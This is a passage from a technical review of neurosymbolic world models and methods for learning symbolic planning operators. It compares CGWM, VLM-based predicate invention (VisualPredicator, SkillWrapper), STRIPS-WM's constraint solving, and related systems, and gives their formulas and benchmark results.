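In *Neurosymbolic Learning of Interpretable World Models*, Andreoni, Ronzani and colleagues (2026) use rules to train Concept-Grounded World Models (CGWM), which they test on two grid games. In Two Rooms, an agent must step on a button to open a door and then reach a goal in the other room without stepping on lava. The six predicates are agent, goal, wall, lava, button and door, and each takes a grid cell as its argument. The grid has 9 by 15 cells, so the symbolic state has 810 facts.

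The encoder processes each cell's 8 by 8 pixels separately and outputs six truth degrees, which are numbers between 0 and 1. The predictor has nothing to learn. It consists of handwritten transition rules such as

(agent(1,2) ∧ right ∧ ¬wall(1,3)) → X agent(1,3)

If the agent is in cell (1,2) and moves right, and cell (1,3) is not a wall, then the agent will be in (1,3) at the next step. In this temporal logic, X means "at the next step", G means "at every step" and F means "at some step". Because the truth degrees are numbers, a small change in the encoder's output causes a small change in the predicted state, so training can adjust the encoder through the rules.

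People also write two other kinds of formula. Constraints hold in every recording, for example that exactly one cell contains the agent. Specifications hold only in some recordings. Each recording comes with a yes-or-no label for each specification, but nobody labels individual images or cells. Two Rooms has three specifications: whether the agent ever reaches the goal, whether it ever steps on lava, and whether the door ever opens.

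The total loss is

L = L_spec + L_cons + L_pred + λL_H

Let v(φ) be the truth degree of a formula φ over a whole recording. Each term is then an average of one of these quantities:

L_spec: −y log v(ω) − (1 − y) log(1 − v(ω))

L_cons: −log v(κ)

L_pred: the cross-entropy between Pred(E(oₜ), aₜ) and E(oₜ₊₁)

L_H: z log z + (1 − z) log(1 − z)

L_spec, the only term that uses labels, compares each specification ω with its label y. L_cons penalises broken constraints κ. L_pred is a JEPA's prediction error with fixed rules in place of the learned predictor. A constant encoder cannot satisfy these terms. If it always put the agent in the same cell, the rules would predict moves that never appeared in its output. If it put the agent nowhere, it would break the constraint that there is exactly one agent. L_H is lowest when every truth degree z is 0.5, which keeps the values from settling at 0 or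 1 too early. Its weight λ falls from 1.5 to zero over the first half of training.

### One rule in numbers

Truth degrees require numerical versions of "and", "or" and "not". Andreoni and colleagues compare two sets of these, called product and Gödel semantics. In both, "not a" is 1 − a, and "if a then b" means "not a, or b".

Consider the constraint that if the agent moves right from (1,2) and is still there afterwards, (1,3) must be a wall:

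G((agent(1,2) ∧ right ∧ X agent(1,2)) → wall(1,3))

Suppose the encoder gives agent(1,2) a value of 0.8 before the move and 0.9 after it. It gives wall(1,3) a value of 0.3. The recorded action was "right", so its value is 1.

| | Product | Gödel |
|---|---|---|
| a and b | ab | the smaller of the two |
| a or b | a + b − ab | the larger of the two |
| The "if" part (antecedent) | 0.8 × 1 × 0.9 = 0.72 | 0.8 |
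| Not the antecedent | 0.28 | 0.2 |
| The rule at this step | 0.28 + 0.3 − 0.084 ≈ 0.50 | 0.3 |

Under product semantics, raising wall(1,3) by 0.1 raises the truth of the rule by 0.072, and changing either agent value also affects it. Under Gödel semantics, only wall(1,3) matters here, because it is the larger of the two values in the "or". The operator G then takes the smallest value over all time steps, so this constraint gets a training signal from only one place at one moment in a whole recording. Product semantics multiplies the steps together, so every step contributes. In Two Rooms, only training with product semantics grounded the predicates.

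The example also shows how training can go wrong. The encoder can make the rule truer by recognising the wall, but also by lowering its confidence that the agent was in (1,2). If it lowers agent to zero everywhere, every rule of this form becomes true without any walls. The constraint that there is exactly one agent discourages this, but in practice training still got stuck. Andreoni and colleagues therefore treat the antecedent as a fixed number during training, so that no gradient flows into it. The agent's estimated position then serves as evidence about the wall, without being changed by the rule.

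They measured grounding by the F1 score, which penalizes both missed facts and false alarms and is 1 when there are none. With 3,200 recordings of Two Rooms, the full method scored 1.00, compared with 0.25 without the blocked gradients and 0.63 without the entropy term L_H. With only 50 recordings, the full method still scored 0.98.

The closest competitor is NeSy-MM, a neurosymbolic Markov model by De Smet and colleagues (2025), which received the same predicates, rules and labels. NeSy-MM samples 100 definite symbolic states from its encoder's output probabilities, applies the rules to each, and learns from how often the results satisfy the constraints and match the labels. It scored 0.78 in Two Rooms. In the other game, Ice Slider, it recognised the rocks and the goal but not the agent. Because both methods had the same knowledge, this comparison is the most informative about the training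 method. However, Andreoni and colleagues had to adapt NeSy-MM, which originally learned from direct labels of the agent's final position.

### Planning with exact rules

CGWM plans by gradient ascent. It starts from the first image, applies the rules to 128 candidate action sequences in parallel, and adjusts the actions to raise the truth degree of "the agent is at the goal at some step". This is close to the planning that LeCun proposed, and it gets around Dawid and LeCun's objection that logic is not differentiable. Gödel semantics with added noise worked better for planning, while product semantics worked better for training. Andreoni and colleagues could use a different semantics for each task because the formulas stay the same.

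The comparison with LeWorldModel looks very one-sided:

| Task | CGWM | LeWorldModel |
|---|---|---|
| Two Rooms with button and door, no lava | 100% | 37.8% |
| Two Rooms, door opens and closes at every step | 94.9% | 7.2% |
| Ice Slider, up to 20 moves | 100% | 69.1% |
| Ice Slider, shortest possible number of moves | 100% | 3.6% |

The test favoured LeWorldModel in some respects. It got a reward signal at every frame and about four times as many training steps as CGWM. It also had a separate latent vector for each cell, without which its predictions stopped tracking the agent after a few steps. During a task, it received a new image every five actions and replanned, whereas CGWM planned once and received no further images.

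CGWM, however, had the complete and exact rules of each game. For the changed door, the researchers replaced CGWM's transition rules with correct ones for the new behaviour. LeWorldModel had never encountered such a door and got no further training. The 94.9% therefore measures CGWM's planning when it is given the change, while the 7.2% measures a learned model's performance with no information about it. Part of the gap existed before the change, since LeWorldModel solved only 37.8% of tasks with an ordinary door that it had trained on. The 3.6% in Ice Slider comes from a strict test in which a single wasted move means failure.

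LeWorldModel's weakness was in its predictions. With true labels from just 50 recordings of Two Rooms, a linear probe read the predicates from its latent states almost perfectly. But after 40 predicted steps, the F1 score for the agent and the door was 0.86 with 3,200 training recordings and 0.57 with 50. CGWM stayed at 1.00 with 3,200 recordings, because exact rules applied to a correct state of a deterministic game always give the correct next state. The same rules applied to the probe's output would presumably have predicted just as well. Most of the planning advantage therefore comes from the rules, while the training method removes the need to label cells.

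An agent can also learn its rules. In a similar lava game, the program by Crespo-Fernández and colleagues had settled on 43 logical clauses by step 23 and reached the goal in its second episode, while a standard neural agent first succeeded in episode 129. But that program received its states as ready-made facts, so it had no grounding problem. Andreoni and colleagues suggest learning missing rules as future work, and warn that weaker knowledge may allow reasoning shortcuts, in which symbols take on wrong meanings that still satisfy every rule. They also propose adding learned continuous variables to the symbolic state. For now, CGWM consists of a neural encoder followed by a purely symbolic predictor.

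### Proposing and filtering predicates with a VLM

Nobody can write complete rules for a kitchen, but a VLM can label facts such as "holding" or "open" without task-specific training because it has learned what they usually look like from very large collections of images and text. Three systems use a VLM to propose predicates and label them in images. A separate program then discards the predicates that do not help.

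*VisualPredicator* (Liang, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) has the VLM write each predicate as a short Python program. The program for holding(block) first reads the gripper's sensor and returns false if the fingers are open. Otherwise it crops the image to the robot and the block and asks the VLM whether the robot is holding that block. Other programs use no image. The one for clear(x) checks that no fact on(y, x) is true, so a planner can recompute clear after every step and the operators need not list it among their effects.

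Athalye, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *From Pixels to Predicates*, begin with 3 to 12 demonstrations per task. They give the VLM the images from before and after each skill and ask it to list every fact that might matter, with at least one synonym and one antonym for each. They include these variants because the VLM may label one wording more reliably than another. In a burger-making game, it might list cooked(patty1), grilled(patty1) and uncooked(patty1). A program then replaces the named objects with variables to make lifted predicates.

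*SkillWrapper* (Yang, Hedegaard and colleagues, 2025) starts with no predicates. The robot tries out its skills, and the system records which attempts succeed. It asks the VLM for a new predicate only when the existing ones cannot explain a result. For example, if stack succeeds once and fails once although its known preconditions hold both times, the VLM gets both cases and has to propose a predicate that distinguishes them. The system also requests a new predicate when a success and a failure change the known facts in the same way.

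The robot learns from its own attempts, so it needs a good mix of them. SkillWrapper therefore chooses skill sequences that its current operators predict will partly succeed and partly fail, and that include pairs of skills it has rarely tried in a row.

Athalye and colleagues filter the candidate predicates with the planning-time score of Silver and colleagues. In most of their domains the VLM proposed more than 100 predicates, and a planner that used all of them solved no tasks. Letting the VLM choose a short list also worked less well than using the score. In the burger game, the VLM kept useful predicates such as cooked and chopped, but also raw, available and whole, which it labelled inconsistently.

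At first, VisualPredicator has no successful plans to learn from, so it cannot use the planning score. It instead chooses predicates whose operators separate successful attempts from failed ones, and switches to the planning score later. SkillWrapper uses both successes and failures throughout. Prediction might have worked better as a criterion for Silver and colleagues if their recordings had included failed attempts. The results of both systems are consistent with this, but neither study compares the same criterion with and without failures.

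### How well the learned predicates work

In its block domain, VisualPredicator invented predicates for holding a block, for a clear block and for an empty gripper. With these and the given predicates on and ontable, it learned four operators that closely match unstack, pick-up, put-down and stack from the three-block scene, except that clear never appears among the learned effects.

Liang and colleagues tested VisualPredicator in five simulated domains, on tasks with more objects than the training tasks. It solved nearly all of them, about as many as a planner with handwritten predicates. They also tested ViLa, in which a VLM outputs actions directly from the image. ViLa sometimes tried to take a block from the middle of a stack. A version of VisualPredicator that could use only numerical object features, without questions about images, could not reliably tell whether a jug was inside a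 coffee machine. Learning took many attempts. In one run on the coffee task, the number of failed plans fell from 800 to zero over eight rounds, by which time the system had kept 9 of 46 candidate predicates.

Athalye and colleagues used a real four-legged robot with an arm. It learned to clear and wipe a table from six demonstrations and to operate a juicer from ten, all photographed from the point of view of a person doing the task. In one test, the eraser was at the bottom of a narrow bin, so the robot had to empty the bin before it could wipe the table. They compared their method with a version of ViLa that received the same demonstrations.

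| Test | Learned predicates and a planner | VLM planning directly |
|---|---|---|
| New objects, new room or more objects | 16 of 18 | 13 of 18 |
| New goals | 9 of 12 | 3 of 12 |

The advantage is largest for new goals, where a planner can recombine operators while ViLa tends to imitate the demonstrations. But the numbers are small, and a trial counted as a success if the system produced a correct plan, even if the robot could not carry it out.

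The main test of SkillWrapper used a simulated kitchen with five skills. Easy problems need up to 7 steps and hard ones up to 15. Another ten problems are impossible, so the right response is to return no plan.

| Method | Easy | Hard | Impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten predicates and operators | 81% | 58% | 100% |
| SkillWrapper | 74% | 40% | 100% |
| SkillWrapper without guided exploration | 76% | 24% | 80% |
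| Simulator's own predicates, learned operators | 79% | 22% | 42% |
| ViLa | 46% | 14% | 20% |
| VLM invents predicates from all images at once | 23% | 2% | 63% |
| Random exploration | 4% | 0% | 100% |

Random exploration gets 100% on the impossible problems because it hardly ever finds a plan for anything, so that column means little by itself. The baseline in which the VLM sees all images at once is more informative. It uses the same model, GPT-5, and collects data the same way, but it does not contrast a success with a failure, and it solves far fewer problems. Yang and colleagues describe it as their closest adaptation of the method in *From Pixels to Predicates*. But that method normally has demonstrations and goal predicates, so the result does not show that it is worse when it has them.

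SkillWrapper also proves that if its model captures exactly where each skill succeeds and what it achieves, then every plan in the model works and every solvable problem has a plan in the model. The proof excludes states in which two operators for the same skill predict different effects. Another theorem shows that the model's average error approaches zero as the robot collects more data. That theorem assumes that the VLM always labels the predicates correctly, but this labeling is the weakest part of all three systems.

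### Wrong labels

Athalye and colleagues found that all of their real robot's failures came from wrong labels at test time rather than from the learned operators. Even a low error rate can matter when a planner needs many facts. The three-block scene has 16 facts, and if a VLM labels each one correctly 98% of the time, with independent errors, it gets the whole state right only 72% of the time (0.98¹⁶). This somewhat overstates the danger, because many of those errors would involve facts that the plan does not use.

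Some errors are inconsistencies in the VLM's answers. Liang and colleagues wanted the robot to learn that some blocks were too heavy to lift, so they made the heavy and light blocks of different materials. The VLM proposed the predicates IsWood and IsMetal but could not reliably tell the materials apart in the simulator's images. Black and white blocks did not work either, so the researchers used red and green ones. The VLM was also too unreliable at judging whether the jug was full, so they supplied that predicate themselves. In an example from Athalye and colleagues, the VLM answers "unknown" for available(robot), busy(robot) and free(robot). The system counts "unknown" as false, so it records the robot as neither busy nor free.

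Occlusion is a different problem because the image may not contain the answer. The four-legged robot's cameras could not see its hand, so the researchers provided the predicates for holding something and for an empty hand, and removed every proposal that mentioned the hand. VisualPredicator gives the VLM the previous image, the last action and the earlier truth value. If the arm hides the jug's handle, it helps to know that the last action was a successful pick. Such context can also mislead the VLM. Athalye and colleagues found that the VLM sometimes reasoned from a wrong earlier label, and during training they asked it to check its answers a second time. A VLM that is told which action has just run may also report the expected result instead of the visible one, which would be a serious fault in a system meant to notice failures.

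A predicate can look sensible, and even have correct labels, without determining whether a skill will work. Liang and colleagues give the example of a robot that learns to pour coffee into a single cup. In every successful attempt, the pot is in the machine and contains coffee just before pouring. A learner that keeps every fact common to the successes makes both facts preconditions. With several cups, the robot then puts the pot back in the machine before filling each one, which makes its plans almost twice as long. VisualPredicator avoids this by choosing the shortest preconditions that still exclude the recorded failures.

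The other two systems use looser rules to limit the effect of wrong labels. In simulation, Athalye and colleagues keep a precondition if it holds in at least 80% of the relevant examples, and delete operators that cover less than 5% of a skill's uses. SkillWrapper also drops small groups of unusual effects. Such thresholds can also remove effects that are real but rare.

Better VLMs should help, and Athalye and colleagues used GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which are now old. But in SkillWrapper's robot experiments with GPT-5, even handwritten operators solved only two thirds of the problems in the small training scenes, probably at least partly because of wrong labels. *ExoPredicator* (2025) uses Gemini 2.5 Pro to propose predicates, but deliberately simplifies perception to focus on more complex models of how the world changes.

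### Expert knowledge, labels and model calls

| System | What people supply | Data | VLM calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| CGWM | All predicates, constraints and transition rules | 50 to 3,200 recordings, with one or three yes-or-no labels each | None |
| VisualPredicator | Skills, goal predicates, object features | The robot's attempts at 5 to 20 training tasks | To propose and to label |
| *From Pixels to Predicates* | Skills, goal predicates and some others, a description of every object | 3 to 12 demonstrations, divided into named skills | To propose and to label |
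| SkillWrapper | Skills, objects and their types | The robot's own attempts, marked as successes or failures | To choose what to try, to propose and to label |

CGWM needs very few labels. Fifty recordings of Two Rooms take 150 yes-or-no answers, whereas labelling every fact in a single image would take 810. The effort goes into writing the rules, which had to be complete. The hardest version of the game required 16 constraints as well as the transition rules. Once trained, the small encoder runs once per plan. It also works on new layouts and other grid sizes, but only with kinds of cell it has already learned to recognise.

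A VLM replaces most of this expert work with computation. It has to label every candidate in every recorded state, including the many that the filter later discards. To save time, Athalye and colleagues put all the facts about a state into one query, although they expect separate queries would be more accurate. On the real robot's tasks, the VLM sometimes proposed over 1,000 facts, which made selection extremely slow, so they limited it to 25 per demonstration. After training, the VLM still has to label each new image the robot plans from.

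People also did more than the table shows. On the juicer task, the VLM could not tell whether a cup was under the right valve, whatever the predicate was called. The researchers marked the two areas on the table by hand, which they found necessary both to learn a reasonable model and to label the scene correctly afterwards.

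## Learning operators from a graph of observed transitions

STRIPS-WM, by Ajith and Chamzas, learns only from many thousands of transitions, each made up of an image, the number of an action, and the image that followed. It doesn't get the human-written rules that CGWM starts with, or the human-named skills that the systems with a VLM start with. Action 12 might be "pick up the banana from place 3", but the program gets only the number, and picking up the same banana from place 4 has a different number.

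The first stage turns these recordings into a graph of discrete codes, with an arrow for each recorded action. The second stage assigns every node a row of m bits and every action one operator, choosing both so that the operators reproduce the graph. It has to find the bits and the operators together because neither is given in advance.

### The constraints

Let x(s, p) be the value of bit p at node s. The four masks of action a are pre⁺ (bits that must be 1), pre⁻ (bits that must be 0), add and del. For every recorded arrow from s to s′ under action a, and for every bit p:

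Applicability: x(s, p) ≥ pre⁺(a, p) and x(s, p) + pre⁻(a, p) ≤ 1

Effects: x(s′, p) ≥ add(a, p) and x(s′, p) + del(a, p) ≤ 1

Inertia: |x(s′, p) − x(s, p)| ≤ add(a, p) + del(a, p)

Since the action was taken in state s, its preconditions must have held there. Afterwards, every added bit must be 1 and every deleted bit must be 0. The inertia constraint expresses arithmetically the STRIPS convention that a bit can change only if the action adds or deletes it. Two further constraints prevent an operator from adding and deleting the same bit, or from requiring it to be both 1 and 0.

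A useless solution in which every node has the same bits and every operator is empty satisfies all of this, since every arrow fits when nothing changes. This is collapse again, now in the symbolic stage, and it happens because a recording of successful actions contains no examples of impossible ones.

STRIPS-WM therefore uses untried actions as negative evidence. If a node has at least one outgoing arrow but none for action a, the solver should make a inapplicable there:

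Σₚ [pre⁺(a, p)(1 − x(s, p)) + pre⁻(a, p) x(s, p)] + η(s, a) ≥ 1

The sum counts the preconditions of a that fail at s. At least one must fail, unless the solver sets η(s, a) to 1, which lets a remain possible at s. This slack is necessary because the robot may never have tried a at s. Another slack variable, ξ, lets an operator get one bit of one recorded transition wrong, in case the encoder made a mistake. The applicability constraint has no slack.

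Many solutions usually remain, and the solver ranks them by four totals:

1. the number of bits on which operators and recorded arrows disagree (Σξ)
2. the number of exceptions to the negative evidence (Ση)
3. the number of added and deleted bits
4. the number of preconditions

The order is strict, so an improvement lower on the list can't make up for a loss higher up. The search runs on CP-SAT, Google's constraint solver, with five minutes for each value of m. Ajith and Chamzas try several values and keep the smallest that gives a compact explanation.

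### One block and two places

A block is either on the left (node L) or on the right (node R). Action 1 moves it to the right and action 2 moves it back. The recordings contain action 1 at L and action 2 at R, so the untried pairs are action 2 at L and action 1 at R. One bit, p, is enough to distinguish the two nodes.

If p has the same value at both nodes, empty operators reproduce both arrows. But action 1 is possible at L, so it must also be possible at R, which has the same bits. The same goes for action 2, so the solver needs two exceptions.

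Now let p be 1 at L and 0 at R. Action 1 changes p from 1 to 0, so by inertia it must delete p. Action 1 must not be applicable at R, where p is 0, so its operator must require p to be 1. By the same reasoning, action 2 adds p and requires it to be 0.

| Value of p | Disagreements | Exceptions | Effects | Preconditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same at both nodes | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Different | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

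The solver picks the second solution because it ranks exceptions above simplicity. Without negative evidence, it would pick the first. In the second solution, the bit means "the block is on the left". Swapping the bit's values would make it mean "the block is on the right" without changing the score, so the choice between the two meanings is arbitrary. A person would probably use two predicates, one for each place, but then each action would have two effects instead of one.

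The example also shows how negative evidence can mislead. If tapping the block is a third action that works in both places, but the robot tried it only on the left, the solver can rule it out on the right by making p a precondition. This needs no exception, so the learned model will allow tapping only on the left. Slack helps when an exclusion would contradict other evidence, but it doesn't prevent a false exclusion that is consistent with that evidence.

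### From bits back to images

To assign bits to new images, Ajith and Chamzas train a classifier on the recorded images, using the bits of each image's node as labels. At test time, the classifier predicts the bits of the start and goal images, and a breadth-first search finds the shortest sequence of operators from one to the other.

They tested this on three domains. One has three identical blocks in three stacks. The other two have a dinner table with five objects and seven places, one in simulation and one in real photographs.

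| | Blocks | Dinner table, simulated | Dinner table, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | 18 | 70 | 64 |
| Recorded transitions | 5,000 | 12,000 | 3,000 |
| True states in the recordings | 16 | 101 | 71 |
| Nodes in the learned graph | 16 | 101 | 111 |
| Distinct bit patterns | 16 | 101 | 71 |
| Bits | 9 | 35 | 35 |
| Disagreements (Σξ) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Exceptions (Ση) | 0 | 9 | 13 |

On the real images, the encoder had split some arrangements across several nodes, and the solver merged 111 nodes into the correct 71 states. It can do this without being given the number of states because the constraints require some nodes to have the same bits. If the same action from the same node led once to node 40 and once to node 41, a single operator can reproduce both transitions only if nodes 40 and 41 have the same bits.

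The researchers sampled 200 pairs of start and goal images for each distance between the two. They counted a plan as a success only if it reached the goal in a hand-built graph of the true transitions. STRIPS-WM succeeded every time on the blocks and on the real dinner table. Searching the raw graph succeeded in 93.5% of cases on the real dinner table, probably because an action recorded at one split node is missing at its duplicate.

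Without negative evidence, the solver used only two bit patterns for all the nodes of each dinner table, and planning never succeeded. Requiring at least as many patterns as true states did not help much, because the operators still had no preconditions.

Latplan, which learns its bits by reconstructing images, did much worse. When it had to discover its own actions, it found only two to four distinct states in the block domain. When it was given the action numbers, its best model represented the 16 states with 13 nodes and solved 67 of 600 planning tasks. Ajith and Chamzas then ran their solver on that 13-node graph and solved 113. Better operators therefore help even when the encoder is poor, but no solver can separate two arrangements that the encoder has put into one node. The comparison used the 2020 version of Latplan, which lacks the later method for learning preconditions.

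The learned bits are only occasionally readable. In the block domain, bit 8 becomes true only when the robot puts a block in position 7, and false only when it removes one from there. On the simulated dinner table, putting the banana in place 7 changes 10 of the 35 bits, while a handwritten operator would need about four changes: the banana is in place 7, the place is no longer free, the hand is empty, and the hand no longer holds the banana.

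### Why exact operators can give wrong plans

On the simulated dinner table, success falls as tasks get longer, even though the operators reproduce every recorded transition exactly. The classifier is unlikely to be the cause, since it made no errors on undisturbed images of the 101 known states. Ajith and Chamzas say only that agreement with the recordings does not guarantee correct plans, but a more specific explanation seems to fit their numbers.

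From a known state, a recorded action always leads to the right known state. A plan can therefore go wrong only through an untried action that the operators still allow, and there are nine such pairs of state and action. Training does not constrain the results of these actions, so they may produce a bit pattern that matches none of the 101 states. The negative evidence covers only 101 of the roughly 34 billion patterns that 35 bits can form, so the operators may allow many impossible moves from a pattern outside that set. The search returns the shortest plan it can find, so it will take a false route whenever that route is shorter than the real one, which is more likely when the real one is long.

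The real dinner table has 13 such pairs and no failures. These pairs are probably a harmless result of merging duplicate nodes, where an action recorded at one node stays possible at the other. The solver merged no nodes in the simulated domain, so the nine pairs there must have another cause.

Some of the "false" routes may be physically possible. If each place and the gripper can hold one object, five objects and seven places allow 6,720 arrangements, but the recordings contain only 101. In one example, the robot starts with a peach in its hand and has to put it down, move a soup can and pick up a mug. Four actions would be enough on a real table, but they pass through an arrangement that is missing from the recordings, and the shortest recorded route takes 20 actions. Since the test graph covers the same recordings, the four-action plan would count as a failure.

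The recordings also include only about 206 of the 7,070 possible pairs of 101 states and 70 actions, or about two per state. But a robot holding an object can put it in any of three free places, and one with an empty hand can pick up any of five objects. Treating unobserved pairs as negative evidence therefore probably rules out more than a third of the moves that would work, so the operators STRIPS-WM learns reflect which moves were recorded as much as which are possible.

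Exploration of the kind SkillWrapper uses could fill such gaps, but STRIPS-WM learns from a fixed set of recordings.

### Operators for any object

STRIPS-WM's operators are propositional. The simulated dinner table needs 35 separate operators for picking things up, and adding a sixth object would require new recordings. The action numbers don't indicate that picking up a banana and picking up a lemon are the same kind of action.

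Constraint solving can also learn lifted operators. Bonet and Geffner (2020) had already learned them, including the predicates, from labelled graphs of small problems. Gösgens, Jansen and Geffner (2024), in *Learning Lifted STRIPS Models from Action Traces Alone*, worked with domains such as the 8-puzzle, which have hundreds of thousands of states and transitions, and checked the learned operators on larger problems. Their data came from exact symbolic domains, though, whereas data from an encoder contains mistakes.

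ROSAME starts from images but gets the vocabulary from people. Xi, Gould and Thiébaux (2024), in *Neuro-Symbolic Learning of Lifted Action Models from Visual Traces*, introduced it as a network that assigns roles. For each combination of an operator and a predicate, such as stack(x, y) and clear(y), it estimates the probability of four roles: none, added, required, or required and then deleted. If a fact is true with probability s before an action, its probability afterwards is

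s′ = s(1 − del) + (1 − s) · add

A second network extracts the facts from the images, and the two networks train together until the predicted facts match those extracted from the next image. As in STRIPS-WM, recordings of successful actions leave the preconditions undetermined. ROSAME tends to make a fact a precondition if it is true both before and after an action, whereas STRIPS-WM keeps only the preconditions it needs to rule out untried actions.

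The 2024 system required the robot's actions as input. *Learning Lifted Action Models from Unsupervised Visual Traces* (Xi, Gould and Thiébaux, 2026) removes this requirement by adding a third network that predicts each action from the facts before and after it. The three networks can then reinforce one another's errors. For example, confusing pick-up(A) with unstack(A, B) incurs little penalty because the two look so similar, and the operators adapt to the wrong prediction.

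The remedy is an integer program, a search over yes-or-no variables under linear constraints. After the first 50 rounds of training, it takes three or four recordings per round, along with all the networks' current predictions about them. It searches for states, actions and operators that obey the STRIPS rules exactly and differ as little as possible from those predictions. The results serve as training labels, whose weight shrinks by 1% per round because early corrections are often wrong.

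| Domain | Errors in operators, without and with correction | Actions identified, without and with correction |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks, drawn with handwritten digits | 10 → 0 | 14% → 85% |
| Blocks, rendered | 4 → 0 | 67% → 89% |
| Moving balls between rooms | 6 → 0 | 8% → 100% |
| Towers of Hanoi | 0 → 0 | 58% → 81% |
| Parcel delivery | 0 → 0 | 99.7% → 99.6% |
| 8-puzzle | 0 → 0 | 97% → 93% |

A learned model can have an error count of zero even if its operators have the wrong names. In the learned block model, the operator called "pickup" requires holding(x) and puts the block on the table, and "putdown" does the reverse. Such mismatches are unavoidable without action labels, so somebody has to match the names to the robot's skills before it can carry out a plan.

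The method also depends on a lot of prior information. People supply the predicates, the number and type of each operator's arguments, the objects, and all the facts at the start and end of each recording. The recordings are short, with three steps in the block domains and at most nine elsewhere, because the integer program quickly becomes too slow as they get longer. The operators apply to any number of blocks, but the network that reads the images has one output for each of the 36 facts about five particular blocks, so adding a sixth block would require a new network.

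A robot can also find lifted predicates in the geometry of its demonstrations. Shah, Nagpal and Srivastava (2025), in *From Real World to Logic and Back*, start with demonstrations that nobody has labelled or divided into skills. An earlier version, *From Reals to Logic and Back* (2024), explains the central idea. A gripper may grasp a cup anywhere on a table, so its absolute position says little. Its position relative to the cup is nearly the same every time. The program looks for regions of relative positions with a high value of

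(share of demonstrations that pass through the region) / (size of the region)

If every demonstration passes through a region that makes up 1% of all relative positions, the value is 100. The program turns such a region into a predicate, here something like holding(gripper, cup), that applies to every object of the same type. Entering or leaving a region becomes an action. The program thus creates predicates and actions together, whereas Konidaris and colleagues had to start with the skills.

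The 2025 version handled up to 18 times as many objects as the training tasks contained, and Shah and colleagues report that it performed about as well as handcrafted models. But the earlier version, at least, takes the exact positions of all objects as input and assumes that nothing is hidden. The method and STRIPS-WM each solve a part of the problem that the other leaves open.

### When the image does not show the state

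STRIPS-WM assigns every image to one node and then treats that assignment as certain. But if the gripper is outside the camera's view after pick-up(A), the image may look the same whether or not the robot is holding A. NeSyAM, the system in *Neurosymbolic Action Model Learning under Partial Observability* (Kikaj, De Smet and colleagues, 2026), keeps such facts uncertain and uses the rest of the recording to infer them. It combines ROSAME's four roles with NeSy-MM, the method that competed with CGWM.

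Suppose NeSyAM's current estimate for holding(x) under pick-up(x) is 0.2 for no role, 0.6 for added, 0.1 for required, and 0.1 for required and deleted. If holding(A) was false before the action, the last two roles are impossible, because the action did take place. The chance that holding(A) is now true is therefore

0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75

Later images and the known final facts raise or lower this figure. If the next action is stack(A, B) and the recording ends with A on B, the robot must have been holding A.

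Like ROSAME, NeSyAM gets its predicates, action names and final facts from people, and it must also be given the actions. In six visual domains with intact images, it found all the true preconditions and effects, but ROSAME did better when the score also covered combinations that should have no role. With parts of the images hidden, NeSyAM found the true preconditions and effects more consistently, but neither method was clearly better on the wider score.

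### Chance, delay and outside causes

An operator in STRIPS-WM always has the same result, but real grasps sometimes slip. If picking up a mug leads once to a held mug and once to a mug still on the table, the solver treats the two outcomes like nodes 40 and 41. It must either give them the same bits or accept a disagreement, which it ranks last. The rule that merges duplicates can therefore also merge states that differ.

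In tests with a simulated robot arm, Ajith and Chamzas's system responded to failed actions by taking a new image and planning again. This worked as long as the new arrangement was one of the 101 known ones, but the system never recovered when an object came to rest between two places.

A jug under a running tap breaks two other STRIPS assumptions, because it fills with a delay and without any further action by the robot. *ExoPredicator* replaces operators with causal processes, some started by the robot and others running by themselves. Each has conditions that must hold at the start, conditions that must hold throughout, effects, a strength that makes the effects more or less likely, and a probability distribution for the delay. In a kitchen domain it learned these two, among others:

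| Conditions, at the start and throughout | Effect | Typical delay |
|---|---|---|
| the tap is on, the jug is under it | the jug is full | 33 time steps |
| the burner is on, the jug is on it, the jug is full | the jug is hot | 18 time steps |

The planner skips from one change in the facts to the next, so it never simulates the rising water. It can also choose to wait. The robot can switch on the burner while the jug fills, since this takes about 32 steps in the learned model.

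To learn a process, the program cuts its recordings wherever a fact changes and groups the pieces in which the same facts changed. A language model proposes a few sets of conditions for each group. The program then scores each proposal by how well it predicts the timing and outcome of the recorded changes, favoring short descriptions. Without the language model, the program could have to score up to 2⁵⁰ sets of conditions. People supply the skills, some basic predicates and the processes for the robot's own actions. Training starts with one or two demonstrations.

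The system solved nearly all the test tasks in three simulated domains and over 80% in two others, including the kitchen. VisualPredicator performed poorly even when given all the necessary predicates. It tried to model the filling of the jug as an effect of waiting, but its preconditions can mention only objects that appear in the skill or its effects, so they could not include the tap. Timing also mattered, since a handwritten model that gave every process the same delay solved almost no tasks.

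In the kitchen, water spills if the tap runs with no jug under it, and also if the jug is already full. The system learned only the first cause, probably because it fits one process to each group of identical changes, and both kinds of spill change the same fact.

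## Discovering operators by compressing observed changes

STRIPS-WM looks for operators that satisfy a set of constraints. Another approach is to look for operators that shorten a record of changes. If people in a collection of stories keep giving each other things, a "give" operator saves recording each time that one person lost an object and another gained it. Peter Balogh's *Do Neurons Dream of Primitive Operators?* presents a program that finds operators this way, and proposes letting a JEPA supply the states. Balogh did not build the JEPA part, and tested the program on facts from templates or text. Nobody appears to have published the full combination since.

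### DreamCoder

Balogh adapted a method from DreamCoder (Ellis, Wong and colleagues, 2020), a system that learns to write small programs. DreamCoder starts with a library of basic functions and a set of tasks, such as sorting a list, each defined by a few examples. In its "wake" phase, it searches for programs that solve the tasks. In its "sleep" phase, it looks for pieces that several solutions share and adds the most useful ones to the library as new functions. It also trains a neural network, partly on random programs built from the library, to guide later searches.

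A new function is worth adding if it reduces the total description length:

D = length(library) + Σ length(programᵢ, written with the library)

Each function added makes the library longer and some programs shorter, so it has to be used often enough to save more length than it adds. In the full version, a program's length is −log₂ of its probability, so common pieces get short codes.

DreamCoder rewrites its solutions in equivalent forms before comparing them, because two programs can use the same idea but have no text in common. It extracted a function that applies any given operation to each element of a list from two programs, one that doubles every number and one that subtracts one from every number. For this example, the system stored about 10¹⁴ possible rewrites in a compact shared structure instead of listing them.

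The resulting library made new tasks solvable. DreamCoder's program for sorting a list uses five function calls. The same program needs 32 calls when written with only the starting functions, and Ellis and colleagues estimate that a brute-force search would take more than 10⁷² years to find it. On a set of text-editing problems, the share solved within ten minutes rose from 3.7% to 79.6%. The system also learned to plan how a simulated hand should copy block towers, and its library grew to include arches, staircases and bridges. It solved nearly all the new tower tasks, while versions lacking either library learning or the neural network solved at most 60%.

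### Compressing changes

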